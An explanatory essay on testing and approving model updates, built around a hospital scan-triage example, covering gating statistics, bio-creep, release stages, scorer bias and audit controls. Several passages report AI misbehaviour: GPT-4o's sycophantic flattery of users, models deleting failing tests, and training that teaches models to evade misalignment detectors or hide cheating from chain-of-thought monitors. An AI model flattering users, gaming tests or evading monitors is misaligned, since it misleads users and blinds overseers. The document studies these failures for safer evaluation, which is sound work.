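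Suppose the network sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 and uses one primary and one protected measure, with 5,000 paired cases for each. For differences between −1 and 1, the rule subtracts a margin of 0.044 for candidate 1 and 0.062 for candidate 10. With a minimum gain of half a percentage point, the first candidate would have to beat the incumbent by 4.9 points on the test scans, and the tenth by 6.7. Candidates rarely improve that much on an incumbent with 90% accuracy. The network would need about 390,000 scans to reduce the first candidate's margin to half a point.

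Much of this strictness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold even for versions that disagree on every case. Lonkar notes that bounds based on the observed variance can be tighter. If the two versions disagree on 4% of scans, one such bound, empirical Bernstein, reduces the margins to about 1.5 points for candidate 1 and 2.2 points for candidate 10. The network could also plan for exactly 12 candidates and divide the error equally among them. The margin under Hoeffding's inequality would then be 5.2 points for every candidate, instead of rising from 4.4 to 6.3.

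The rule comes from a single-author preprint that includes no test on a real agent. Lonkar acknowledges that its mathematics is standard; the contribution is the way it combines the parts. A team could adopt the structure, with two kinds of measure and an error allowance for the whole series, and replace the bound with one suited to its own data.

### How valid tests can approve a decline

Even if every test gives the correct result, the model can get steadily worse. Suppose the hospital network allows a loss of two percentage points in the share of urgent scans flagged and compares each candidate only with the incumbent. Each month's candidate flags a share half a point lower than the last but is slightly more accurate overall. With enough test scans, all 12 candidates correctly pass because each loss is within the margin. By the end of the year, the share of urgent scans flagged has fallen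 from 80% to 74%.

A new drug may pass a trial by being not much worse than an existing one, then serve as the standard for the next drug, and so on. Researchers who study drug trials call the decline that can result *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same effect in updates to models that sort patients into two groups, such as sick and healthy. The models are judged on sensitivity, the share of sick patients they identify, and specificity, the share of healthy patients they clear. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one of these and loses no more than five points on the other.

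In one simulation, a developer proposes updates that lose 2.5 points on one measure and gain 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure loses. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. In a second simulation, the proposals improve for 15 rounds and then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the results for different comparators, averaged over 50 runs. It includes the highest average number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds, where a bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier.

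| Candidate must pass against | Bad approvals, steady decline | Final sensitivity | Bad approvals, rise and fall | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every update passes | not given | no better than chance | 15.0 | 71.1% |
| The last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| The first version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 0.00 | 77.8% | 0.00 | 79.9% |
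| No updates allowed | 0.00 | 78.8% | 0.00 | 69.7% |

Only the comparison with every approved version did well in both simulations. In the first simulation, sensitivity fell by about seven points when candidates were compared only with the last version. Comparing them only with the first version failed in the second simulation because that version was weak, so once the model had improved, a candidate could lose most of the progress and still beat it.

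Feng and colleagues make these comparisons in a fixed order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stop at the first failure, so they don't have to divide the error rate among them. A bad candidate can pass only if it gets through the first comparison it ought to fail, so its chance of approval is at most the error rate of that one comparison. Across candidates, their policy allows 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 rounds. Each new candidate uses up some of this allowance, which becomes available again when the candidate's test leaves the 15-round window. In a variant, the developer earns extra allowance by showing that an approved version is clearly better than the previous benchmark. This variant gave almost the same results in these two simulations.

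These guarantees need a stable population. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, their policy approved versions that looked better only for a while. Specificity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated. For this reason, Feng later argued that choosing one approval strategy in advance is hard, because the best choice depends on how stable the data are and how good the proposals tend to be. The method in that later paper adjusts its own caution but still follows a rule written beforehand.

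### Replacing the reference version

Lonkar's fixed reference version prevents bio-creep on protected measures. If no approved candidate may fall more than two points below the reference, the measure can't fall further than that, even after a hundred approvals. But the rule has the same weakness as the comparison with the first version. Suppose the reference flags 80% of urgent scans and the incumbent has reached 88%. A candidate that flags 80% would still pass the protected test, and could be promoted for a small gain in accuracy. The network can prevent this by also testing protected measures against the incumbent, or by adopting a newer reference as the model improves.

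Moving the reference could let bio-creep back in, so Lonkar requires a *bridge test* between the old reference and its replacement. It needs fresh data and its own share of the error rate, and the new reference may fall below the old one only by a set tolerance $\rho$. After $K$ replacements, any approved version $A$ satisfies

$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\left(\epsilon_K + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\right),$$

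where $Q$ is the true score on the protected measure, $A^{(0)}$ is the original reference and $\epsilon_K$ is the current non-inferiority margin. The bound follows from adding up the largest possible loss at each step. If the network allows two points against the current reference and half a point at each bridge, then after four replacements the total loss can't exceed four points. If it instead compared 48 monthly updates only with one another, with the same two-point margin, the permitted losses would add up to 96 points.

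The bound holds at the chosen error rate as long as the measure and the patient population stay the same. If the network opens a children's ward, it can't add a loss measured on adults to one measured on a mixture of adults and children. It could rerun the original reference on the new population if it has kept a working copy.

### What strict gates cost

Strict tests delay or block good updates. Feng and colleagues measured this in a simulation where the developer retrained the model on a growing supply of data, so most updates were improvements. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92% when every update passed automatically, 84% when updates were tested against the last version, and 82.5% when they were tested against every approved version.

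The strict policies caught up because small improvements accumulated until they were large enough to detect. Catching up is harder when each proposal builds on the last approved version. In another simulation, every proposal was a large improvement on the version in service, so a missed approval also held back later candidates. Average sensitivity was 79% with automatic approval and 75% with the strictest policy. Neither simulation included many harmful updates, the situation in which a gate's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

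Lonkar's rule can require even more data. In its simulation, good candidates had a true gain of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, and needed to show a gain of at least 0.05. With 5,000 cases for the test and another 5,000 to check the scorer, the rule accepted between 53% and 76% of them, depending on the scorer's bias. With 20,000 of each, it accepted them all. The simulation was harsher than most real tests because the two versions differed on every case. For a rule with three measures, Lonkar calculates that reliably confirming a gain 0.10 above the minimum would take about 17,000 test cases per measure for the first candidate and about 46,000 for the hundredth, plus four times as many to check the scorer.

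Feng and colleagues concede that none of their policies can limit errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. They suggest letting automatic rules handle routine updates, with a thorough expert review every couple of years. For the hospital network, this might mean renewing the error allowance after each review.

### Testing on part of the data

One way to reduce the cost is to test on fewer cases when the answer is clear. Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGATE*, propose a method for teams that have a fixed amount of time for labelling, training and evaluation in each update cycle:

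1. For the first few cycles, the team evaluates each candidate on both the full test set and a random slice, and records whether the two lead to the same decision.
2. Once they agree often enough, for example 98% of the time, the team evaluates only on the slice.
3. It repeats the full evaluation at regular intervals.
4. It also runs the full evaluation whenever the slice score is close to the threshold.

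They tested this on 36 versions of a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. A version passed if its accuracy was at least 80% on 872 reviews. Partial and full evaluation agreed for 35 of the 36 versions. The exception scored 80.27% on the full test, just above the threshold. Agreement depended heavily on the threshold. At 95%, close to the scores of the best versions, a test on 10% of the reviews agreed with the full test only 81% of the time.

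In a simulation of 100 update cycles, with a full evaluation every ten cycles, the method saved 66% of evaluation compute. No version passed that should have failed, but Chakraborty and colleagues explain that this was bound to happen because they drew the simulated cycles from the same pool of runs, where the two evaluations almost always agreed. The safeguard near the threshold is also weaker than it seems. It applied when the slice score was within two points of 80%, but a 10% slice has only 87 reviews, so its standard error is about four points. A version with a full score of 77% would reach 82% on such a slice roughly one time in eight, and so pass without further checks.

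Each partial evaluation saved about six seconds on one graphics processor, but computing is not always the main expense. In the hospital, running the model on a thousand scans costs little compared with having radiologists label them. A slice of 100 scans would need fewer labels, but monthly candidates tend to score close to the incumbent, and slices are least reliable when scores are close. The method suits a team that needs to screen out poor candidates quickly. The full test can be wrong even when a slice agrees with it, so a team still needs an error rate for the final decision.

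### How the candidate was built

A gate can also look more useful than it is if the candidates are poor for an avoidable reason. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested this on three public collections of network traffic, where the task is to distinguish attacks from normal activity. In their original setup, the incumbent had trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, but each challenger had only 512. The challengers also had to use the incumbent's preprocessing, which scaled the data according to the old traffic.

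The study compared three policies: never updating, always deploying the challenger, and a simple gate that deployed the challenger if it did at least as well as the incumbent on 32 labelled examples. The table gives the results, in percentage points of balanced accuracy, for one collection, ToN-IoT, with traffic that changed gradually.

| Challenger | Always deploying, compared with never updating | Gate, compared with always deploying |
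|---|---|---|
| 512 examples of each kind, incumbent's preprocessing | −4.95 | +5.56 |
| 512 examples of each kind, own preprocessing | +1.03 | +0.64 |
| 2,000 examples of each kind, own preprocessing | +2.44 | +0.01 |

Updating looks dangerous and the gate looks essential in the first row, but in the last row updating helps and the gate adds no benefit. The rows aren't perfectly comparable because the last one comes from a separate set of random runs, but those runs also included challengers with 512 examples, and updating helped there too. On another collection, a stricter gate that also rejected ties lowered balanced accuracy by 0.34 points because it rejected useful updates.

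The team could therefore improve its candidates instead of relying on the gate to reject them, but going from 512 to 2,000 examples of each kind requires 2,976 more labels per candidate, while the gate needs 32. When the traffic did not change, the strict gate prevented most of the harm from the smaller training sets.

An audit of the study's data then weakened one of its findings. Many records in the collections were exact duplicates, and some were in both the training and the test data. After the researchers put all copies of a record on the same side and reran the comparison, the benefit of the larger training set on ToN-IoT fell from 1.00 to 0.38 points. On the other two collections it was 0.53 and 1.67 points. The repeat used new random runs, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

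These are averages, and a gate may be worth having to prevent rare, large losses. In the original set-up on ToN-IoT, the median run lost 2.4 points by always deploying, but seven of the 30 runs lost more than ten. Always deploying did no net harm in 13 replays of real traffic in time order, so the study doesn't show how often such large losses happen in practice. The hospital network should record each candidate's training data and preprocessing along with the test result. Rejecting a candidate trained on too few scans is correct, but it doesn't mean that the network should stop updating.

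### Shadow and canary release

A candidate that passes can still fail in service, for instance because it runs too slowly on a busy day or can't read files from one type of scanner. The network can look for such faults without risk to patients by running a *shadow release*, in which the candidate processes live scans alongside the incumbent but radiologists see only the incumbent's flags. If the candidate crashes on files from portable scanners or flags twice as many scans as expected, the network finds out before radiologists rely on it.

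A shadow release can't show how people respond to the new version. For that, the network needs a *canary release*, which puts the candidate into real use at, say, one of its ten hospitals. Lonkar advises choosing the type of release based on what the software can do. A canary may be enough for a program that only summarises documents, while one that changes records may need a shadow release or human approval for each action.

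The network should also decide in advance how long this stage lasts, what would end it and who has the authority to end it. Staff will check the results every day, so an ordinary 5% test would have the same problem as adding data to an inconclusive result. They need either fixed limits, such as a maximum response time, or a statistical test designed for repeated checks. The canary can be smaller or longer for riskier changes, as long as the network classifies the risk before it sees the test results.

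A canary is a poor way to detect small losses in accuracy. If one hospital has 100 urgent scans in a month and the incumbent would flag 80 of them on average, the count can vary by four or more through chance. A candidate that would flag only 75 on average would often go unnoticed. Unless the network also runs the incumbent in the background at the canary hospital, the two versions serve different patients, which makes the comparison less precise than the promotion test. A month without visible problems at that hospital therefore doesn't justify promoting a candidate whose test was inconclusive.

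If the canary fails, the network restores the incumbent, a step it should have practised beforehand. Restoring the old version doesn't undo a late diagnosis or an email that an agent has already sent. If engineers use the failure to repair the candidate, the repaired version goes back to the first step as a new candidate and takes the next number in the error count.

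## When training and testing share a scorer

The hospital network can still promote a worse version if its *scorer* is faulty, even if it freezes its candidate, draws fresh scans from new patients and writes down its decision rule in advance. The scorer is whatever turns a model's outputs into a score, such as a set of labels, a panel of human raters or another model acting as judge. All scorers make mistakes. When engineers train a candidate using a scorer, the candidate learns the scorer's mistakes, and a test with the same scorer marks them as correct.

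### A false gain that repeats on fresh scans

Suppose the radiologists have no time to label scans, so a program reads their reports and labels each scan as urgent or routine. Some patients recovering from a collapsed lung still have a chest drain, a tube that lets out trapped air. Their scans are routine, but the program labels these scans as urgent because the reports mention the collapsed lung. These scans make up 50 in every thousand, and the program labels all the others correctly.

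The incumbent was trained on the radiologists' labels and gets 90% of scans right, including 45 of the 50 with drains. The candidate was trained on the program's labels. It flags every scan with a drain and gives the same answers as the incumbent on the other 950 scans.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy by the program's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Candidate | 85.5% | 90.5% |
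| Gain | −4.5 points | +4.5 points |

This false gain would persist on new scans because patients with drains keep arriving, whereas the excess in a lucky winner's score would not. The false gain would appear even if the incumbent's flags did not influence the radiologists' reports.

The program would do far less harm if the network used it only for testing. A candidate trained on the radiologists' labels would probably handle drains much as the incumbent does. Both models' scores would then be about four points too low, but the difference between them would still be roughly right.

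### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback. The company published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

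The update had gone through a cycle similar to that of the hospital's monthly candidates. Engineers test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the highly rated answers become more likely. For this update OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

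Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence that could have revealed the problem:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users, with no measure of sycophancy |

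The testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether their vague unease justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

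The shared signal explains the A/B result well. The test used a finished candidate and new conversations, but one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training. If that feedback rewarded flattery in training, it would do so again in the test. The test also measured which of two answers users preferred and how much they used the product. These measures were separate from the added reward signal, but they also depend partly on what people enjoy at the time, so a flattering model might have done well on them even if OpenAI had never trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

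The offline tests need a different explanation because, as OpenAI describes them, they covered too little to catch sycophancy and could look good whatever the reward signals had been. OpenAI calls its account of the training an early assessment, and neither post gives results for a version trained without the new signal. Users' stored memories also made the sycophancy worse in some cases. So we can't tell how much of it came from the buttons.

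OpenAI's decision to launch was a separate mistake. The testers' impressions depended less on users' approval than the other evidence did, but OpenAI set them aside because of that approval. When a scorer that shaped the candidate disagrees with one that did not, the second should get more weight than its sample size alone would justify.

Afterwards OpenAI made behaviour problems a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. OpenAI had already promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction may be a better signal to train on, but once it is part of the reward, a high score on it is weaker evidence that the next update is good.

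### Checking the scorer against a reference

A team may have no choice but to use a cheap scorer for most of its work. Lonkar proposes checking it against a *reference procedure*, a slower and more trustworthy way of scoring, such as a program that can verify answers exactly or a panel of people following a fixed protocol. The check fits into Lonkar's adoption rule as follows:

1. The team freezes the candidate and draws two separate samples of fresh cases.
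2. On the first sample, the everyday scorer compares the candidate with the incumbent. This gives a cautious lower bound on the gain, $L^E$.
3. On the second sample, both scorers compare the two versions. For each case, the team subtracts the gain according to the reference from the gain according to the everyday scorer. The average difference, $\bar w$, shows how far the everyday scorer favours the candidate.
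4. The team calculates an upper bound on that favouritism and subtracts it from the first result.

With $m$ cases in the second sample and an allowed error chance of $c$, the calculation is

$$L^R = L^E - U, \qquad U = \bar w + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}.$$

In the chest-drain example, the program's labels show a gain of 4.5 points, but radiologists reading the scans afresh would find a loss of 4.5. Subtracting the average difference of 9 points turns the apparent gain into the true loss, before any margin for chance. Lonkar requires a new check for every candidate because an update may change the style of a model's outputs, which could change how closely the two scorers agree.

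Lonkar tested this check in the simulation that gave good candidates a true gain of 0.25 and required them to show at least 0.05. Each campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Harmful candidates had a true loss of 0.10. The everyday scorer added a fixed amount of optimism to every candidate's gain. This table gives results for 5,000 cases in each sample.

| Scorer's optimism | Harmful candidate's apparent gain | Campaigns that accepted a harmful candidate, no check | With the check | Good candidates accepted, with the check |
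|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 76% |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 66% |

The optimism values in the second column account for the results in the third. An optimism of 0.25 lifts a harmful candidate well above the required gain, while an optimism of 0.10 leaves it below. All ten candidates would be good by chance in about three of 3,000 campaigns, so the unchecked gate probably failed in every campaign that had a harmful candidate. Increasing the sample to 80,000 cases left the number of failed campaigns at 2,997.

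The last column is harder to understand, because the acceptance rate should be nearly the same in all three rows. The check removes the optimism whatever its size, and a calculation from the set-up Lonkar describes gives about 68% each time. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the main result is unaffected because it follows from simple arithmetic.

The check also fails if its cases differ from those in the test. In another simulation, the scorer's optimism was 0.25 on the test cases but 0.05 on the cases used to check it. After the correction, a harmful candidate appeared to have a gain of 0.10, and all 3,000 campaigns accepted at least one harmful candidate, even with 100,000 cases in each sample. The hospital network would make the same error if it tested on scans from its wards but checked the program on scans from outpatients, who rarely have chest drains.

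### When to drop the everyday scorer

A team that can run this check may do better without the everyday scorer, because the second sample already contains reference scores for both versions and the team could use those to decide on promotion. With 5,000 cases in each sample, one primary measure and one protected measure, Lonkar's formulas subtract about 13 points from the first candidate's gain, 4.4 for the test and 8.8 for the check. A direct test on the 5,000 reference-scored cases would subtract only 4.4, and in the simulation it would have accepted nearly all the good candidates.

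Calibration can reduce the number of reference labels needed if the two scorers usually agree and the team replaces Lonkar's worst-case margin with one based on the observed variation. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent disagree on 4% of scans, and the program mislabels a random 5%. If the program labels plenty of scans, calibration would need about a fifth as many reference labels as a direct test to reach the same precision.

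But a candidate trained on the program's labels has learned the program's mistakes, so those mistakes fall on the scans where it differs from the incumbent rather than at random. In the chest-drain example, they account for every disagreement between the two versions, and calibration would need four times as many reference labels as a direct test. The network should therefore use the program to screen candidates and ask radiologists to decide between the finalist and the incumbent. The radiologists need to read only the scans on which the two disagree, which is 45 in a thousand here. A chatbot's maker can't reduce the reading this way, because two versions of a chatbot rarely give exactly the same answer.

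Both methods depend on the accuracy of the reference scores. If radiologists also misread scans with drains, a larger sample won't reveal the error. Lonkar recommends fixing the scoring instructions beforehand, hiding from the human raters which version produced each output, and reporting how often the raters disagree. The reference scores must also stay out of training. Engineers could use a list of the program's mistakes to improve it, but those scans would then belong to the adaptation stream.

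### Rejecting with a detector or training against it

OpenAI tests its models for sycophancy. One such test might be to ask a model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and check whether the answer changes to match. A team could reject models that fail, or it could add the test to the reward and train models to pass. The same choice arises with any *misalignment detector*, a test for whether a model behaves in ways or pursues aims that its makers did not intend.

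Suppose that 30% of candidates are sycophantic. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates:

| | Sycophantic | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 300 | 700 |
| Rejected | 270 | 70 |
| Passed | 30 | 630 |

Of the 660 candidates that pass, 30 (4.5%) are sycophantic. If the team discards each failure and trains another candidate without using the test result, the new candidate comes from the same population, so one that passes still has a 4.5% chance of being sycophantic. The team needs about 1.5 attempts on average to get a pass.

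Training on the detector changes the population of candidates it tests. The easiest way to raise the score may be a small adjustment, such as giving consistent answers to paired questions, that leaves the model as sycophantic as before everywhere else. If training teaches every candidate only to pass, all 1,000 pass and 30% of them are still sycophantic, so the detector provides no information about which ones they are.

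Retraining only the 340 rejected candidates until they pass has a similar effect. If retraining removes the sycophancy from half of the 270 sycophantic ones, 165 of the 1,000 candidates (16.5%) will still be sycophantic. Retraining would have to fix at least 94% of the 270 to do better than discarding the rejected candidates.

Training on the detector could produce mostly sound candidates from the start, particularly if it begins before the unwanted behaviour is well established. If it reduced the share of sycophantic candidates from 30% to 3%, the team would be better off than with rejection alone, even though every candidate would now pass. But the team couldn't use the detector to check whether this had happened, because every candidate would also pass if training had only taught them to evade it.

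The case for rejection depends on assumptions too. Retries are rarely independent, since the same people usually train successive candidates by much the same method. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the method is faulty and produces only sycophantic models. The chance that the first candidate to pass is sycophantic is then 4.5% if it passes on the first try, 30% if it follows one failure, and 79% if it follows two. After repeated failures, the team should suspect its method even if the next candidate passes.

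Rejection also works poorly when sound candidates are rare. If 90% of candidates were sycophantic, half of those that passed this detector would be too. Few teams retry blindly after a failure. They look at what failed and change the next attempt, which brings the process closer to training on the detector. But as with a reused test set, a few pass-or-fail results give engineers much less to exploit than a reward applied to millions of answers.

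Cost is a stronger reason to train on a detector, since a developer may not be able to afford to discard several large models. The developer could train on one detector and use another only to reject models. Suppose training on the first leaves 165 sycophantic models in 1,000, as above, and the second has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently of the first. Only 2.1% of the models that pass the second detector would be sycophantic. But if both detectors relied on similar questions, training on one could teach models to pass the other, in which case the share of sycophantic models among those that pass would stay at 16.5% or more.

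All these rates are invented for illustration. To estimate them for a real detector, a developer would need models that it knows are sycophantic and has never trained against that detector. It would also have to hope that future models fail in similar ways.

### Keeping a model's reasoning away from the graders

AI developers have begun to apply this idea to the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning many language models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should not continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models without structured safety documentation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the paper's initial guidelines is that the automated graders in this training should not have access to the model's reasoning.

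A model's reasoning can reveal cheating that may not show in its final answer. A model asked to repair a program might write that it will delete the failing test instead, and a monitor that reads this can raise an alarm. If a grader also read it and lowered the reward, training could reduce the cheating or just remove the sentence that mentions it, since either would raise the reward. The guidelines still recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their test environments. Graders can penalise cheating that is visible in a model's actions and leave the reasoning available for checking.

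This protection is partial. Training on answers alone can change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. If engineers notice signs of cheating in the reasoning and redesign the training to prevent it, what they learned from the reasoning also affects later models, though more slowly. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how developers use the reasoning after deployment.

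Developers have also found the rule hard to keep. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen its recent models' reasoning during some of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

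While Anthropic, another AI developer, was training its Mythos model, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same error had affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4.6 also had an earlier, smaller exposure, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after discovering it.

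OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes evaluations of how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI runs these evaluations during training and again before deployment. After an accidental exposure, a developer needs similar measurements to decide whether the model's reasoning is still informative. The developer must make them on cases where it can confirm the cheating without relying on what the model wrote.

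## Audit data, access rules and incident review

By December the hospital network has run 12 promotion tests, all with the same few people running them, scans from the same tenth of patients, and labels from the same radiologists. A fault in that routine may affect all 12 results, and a thirteenth test run the same way won't reveal it. An audit measures the year's progress again using a different procedure.

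### What an audit adds

The network sets aside another group of patients, say those whose record numbers hash to between 10 and 14, and keeps them out of both training and promotion tests. Once a year, people who had no part in the promotions draw 1,000 recent scans from this group, have other radiologists label them, and use them to compare the version in service with the frozen version from January.

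| What the audit changes | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| Other cases | Test scans that leaked into training, or test results that shaped later candidates |
| Other people | Labelling errors, and rules that the testers bent or misunderstood |
| A fixed reference version | Small permitted losses that added up over several promotions |

The yearly comparison also distinguishes real gains from noise better than the monthly ones do. If versions a year apart disagree on 12% of scans, rather than the 4% assumed for a month, the standard error on 1,000 scans rises only from about 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. Twelve real monthly gains of half a point add up to six points, so the gain is twelve times as large while the standard error less than doubles. A thousand scans are therefore enough to tell a yearly gain of six points from a gain of one.

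Auditors should expect some shortfall even when nothing is wrong, because candidates that pass a test have usually had some luck in it. If every candidate had a real gain of half a point and faced a one-sided 5% test on 1,000 scans, about one in five would pass, and those would show an average measured gain of 1.4 points. Adding up the measured gains would overstate the year's progress almost threefold. The lower confidence bounds from the same tests would average about 0.35 points, so they are a better basis for comparison.

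If the audited gain falls well short of those bounds, the auditors can look for the cause:

1. They have their own radiologists relabel a sample of the promotion scans. If the gain shrinks, the original labels were at fault.
2. They search the training data for copies of test scans and check who has had access to the test results.
3. They run the current and January versions on audit patients' scans from earlier in the year. If the gain reappears, the patients or the scanners have probably changed.

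### Who should hold the audit data

The holder of the audit data should have nothing to gain from a model's promotion and should not report to the person in charge of building the model. In the hospital network, the holder could be the department that reviews radiologists' errors, or a university partner. An outside holder is more independent but may know less about the network's scanners, and sharing patient data with one requires legal agreements. A small team could keep the data in-house and ask a statistician from another hospital to run the audit once a year.

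The holder should also run the models, so that engineers hand over a frozen version and never receive the scans. This is harder if the network rents its model from a supplier and sends scans over the internet, because every audit scan passes through the supplier's computers. Unless the contract forbids the supplier to keep the scans, the network should assume that a later model may have trained on them.

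Clinical trials offer a close precedent, since a monitoring committee sees the interim results but the people who could change the trial do not. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers testing of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, compares this arrangement to the "firewall" it recommends between a company's assessment team and its developers. That firewall separates promotion testers from developers. Auditors also need to be separate from the promotion testers, who would otherwise be checking their own work.

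In companion guidance on the same kind of software, FDA advises that the clinicians who set the correct answers should not be those whose readings the study measures, since that would bias the results. For the network's audit, the equivalent is to use radiologists who labelled none of the promotion scans. If all the network's radiologists trained together and make the same mistakes, it needs some from elsewhere.

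### What the auditors may report

The engineers need the least information about the audit, and one sentence is enough if it finds no problem. Managers need the estimated gain and its uncertainty, promotion testers need to know about any faults in their procedure, and regulators may need everything.

Separate pass-or-fail results for ten patient groups reveal more about the audit data than a single overall verdict, because the ten results have 1,024 possible combinations and the verdict has only two.

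If an audit shows that the model misses a dangerous condition, the auditors should tell the engineers what they need to know to repair the model, even though they can then no longer use the audit set to evaluate the repaired version. Keeping the finding secret to preserve the data would defeat the purpose of the audit.

An audit set needs replacing in any of these cases:

- Engineers have seen its scans, its labels, or detailed results.
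- A verdict has influenced a later candidate, and the network made no statistical allowance for this in advance.
- The scans may have entered training data, including a supplier's.
- The scans no longer resemble those that the model handles in service.

The network can usually replace the audit set with new scans from the same patients, just as it draws new promotion scans each month. One audit a year adds 1,000 labels to the 12,000 needed for fresh monthly tests. If engineers have seen individual scans, however, the patients in those scans should move to the adaptation stream. Their replacements must be patients who arrive later, because the network may already have trained on earlier patients.

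A new audit set can be harder or easier than the old one. Before retiring a set because of its age, the auditors should run the January version of the model on both sets. If it scores 90% on the old scans and 87% on the new ones, the three-point drop comes from the scans or their labels, since the model is the same.

### Controls for reused test cases

Replacing every case after every test is expensive, and FDA allows some reuse. It discourages repeated use of test data, though, and prefers new, independent cases whenever the software has been retrained. If a company has changed only how the software displays its marks, testing new readers on the old cases may be enough. A company that reuses cases after retraining should show that the reuse doesn't unreasonably bias the results.

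The guidance covers software that points out possible abnormalities, including on chest X-rays. It excludes software that puts urgent scans first, so it doesn't apply to the hospital network's model. Its recommendations also aren't legally binding. The controls would still suit the network's promotion and audit data.

| Control | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Draw test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time | Developers tuning the software to one fixed test set |
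| Retire data from outdated equipment or imaging methods | A good score on scans unlike those in current practice |
| Set a small, fixed limit on how often a case may be used | The quirks of particular cases shaping version after version |
| Let only summary results past the firewall | Developers learning which cases or patient groups the software got wrong |
| Log who accessed the data, under what test conditions and with what results | Forgotten or unreported tests |
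| Use new readers in each reader study | Readers remembering earlier cases or results |

The random draw works better as the database grows, because tests share fewer scans. If the network draws 1,000 scans for each test from a database of 2,000, two tests share 500 scans on average. If the database holds 10,000 scans, they share 100 on average.

The limit on uses determines how many new labels the network needs. If each test takes $n$ cases and each case may serve $c$ times, the database must gain at least

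$$g = \frac{n}{c}$$

new cases per test. With 1,000 scans per test and a limit of two uses, the network needs 500 new scans a month, or 6,000 a year instead of 12,000. It needs more if it also retires old scans. FDA doesn't say how small the limit should be. The limit also gives no guaranteed margin of error, unlike the calculation that counts possible candidates, but it keeps the data more current than using one set all year.

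The log should include tests that the company never reported, because a submission that covers only the best version doesn't show how many others the company tried. FDA also wants records showing that no test cases leaked into training and that the company finalized the software before the test. FDA's companion guidance asks for a history of how the company collected and used its training and test data.

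A company that reuses cases should also report results separately for the used and unused ones. Suppose 600 of the network's 1,000 scans have been used before, and a candidate gets 92.5% of those right but 90% of the other 400. This could mean the candidate was tuned to the used scans, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. FDA acknowledges that the smaller groups give less precise results and treats the comparison as an indication. The network could learn more by also running the January version on both groups, since a similar gap would suggest that the used scans are easier.

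All these controls depend on people keeping honest records, because a log can show that an engineer opened a file but not that a colleague told the engineer what was in it.

### Plans for future changes

The data controls matter more when a company may release updates without asking the regulator each time, because the same company then builds, tests and approves them. Once FDA has approved a company's plan for future changes, known as a predetermined change control plan, the company runs the tests itself and may release any update that follows the plan. If it later applies to sell a further modified product, FDA wants a summary of those updates but doesn't intend to review their adequacy again.

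These details come from the December 2024 edition of the guidance. FDA's summary of the August 2025 edition describes the same three-part plan: the changes, the method and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the new edition still exempts covered changes from a new application and explains when a change needs one.

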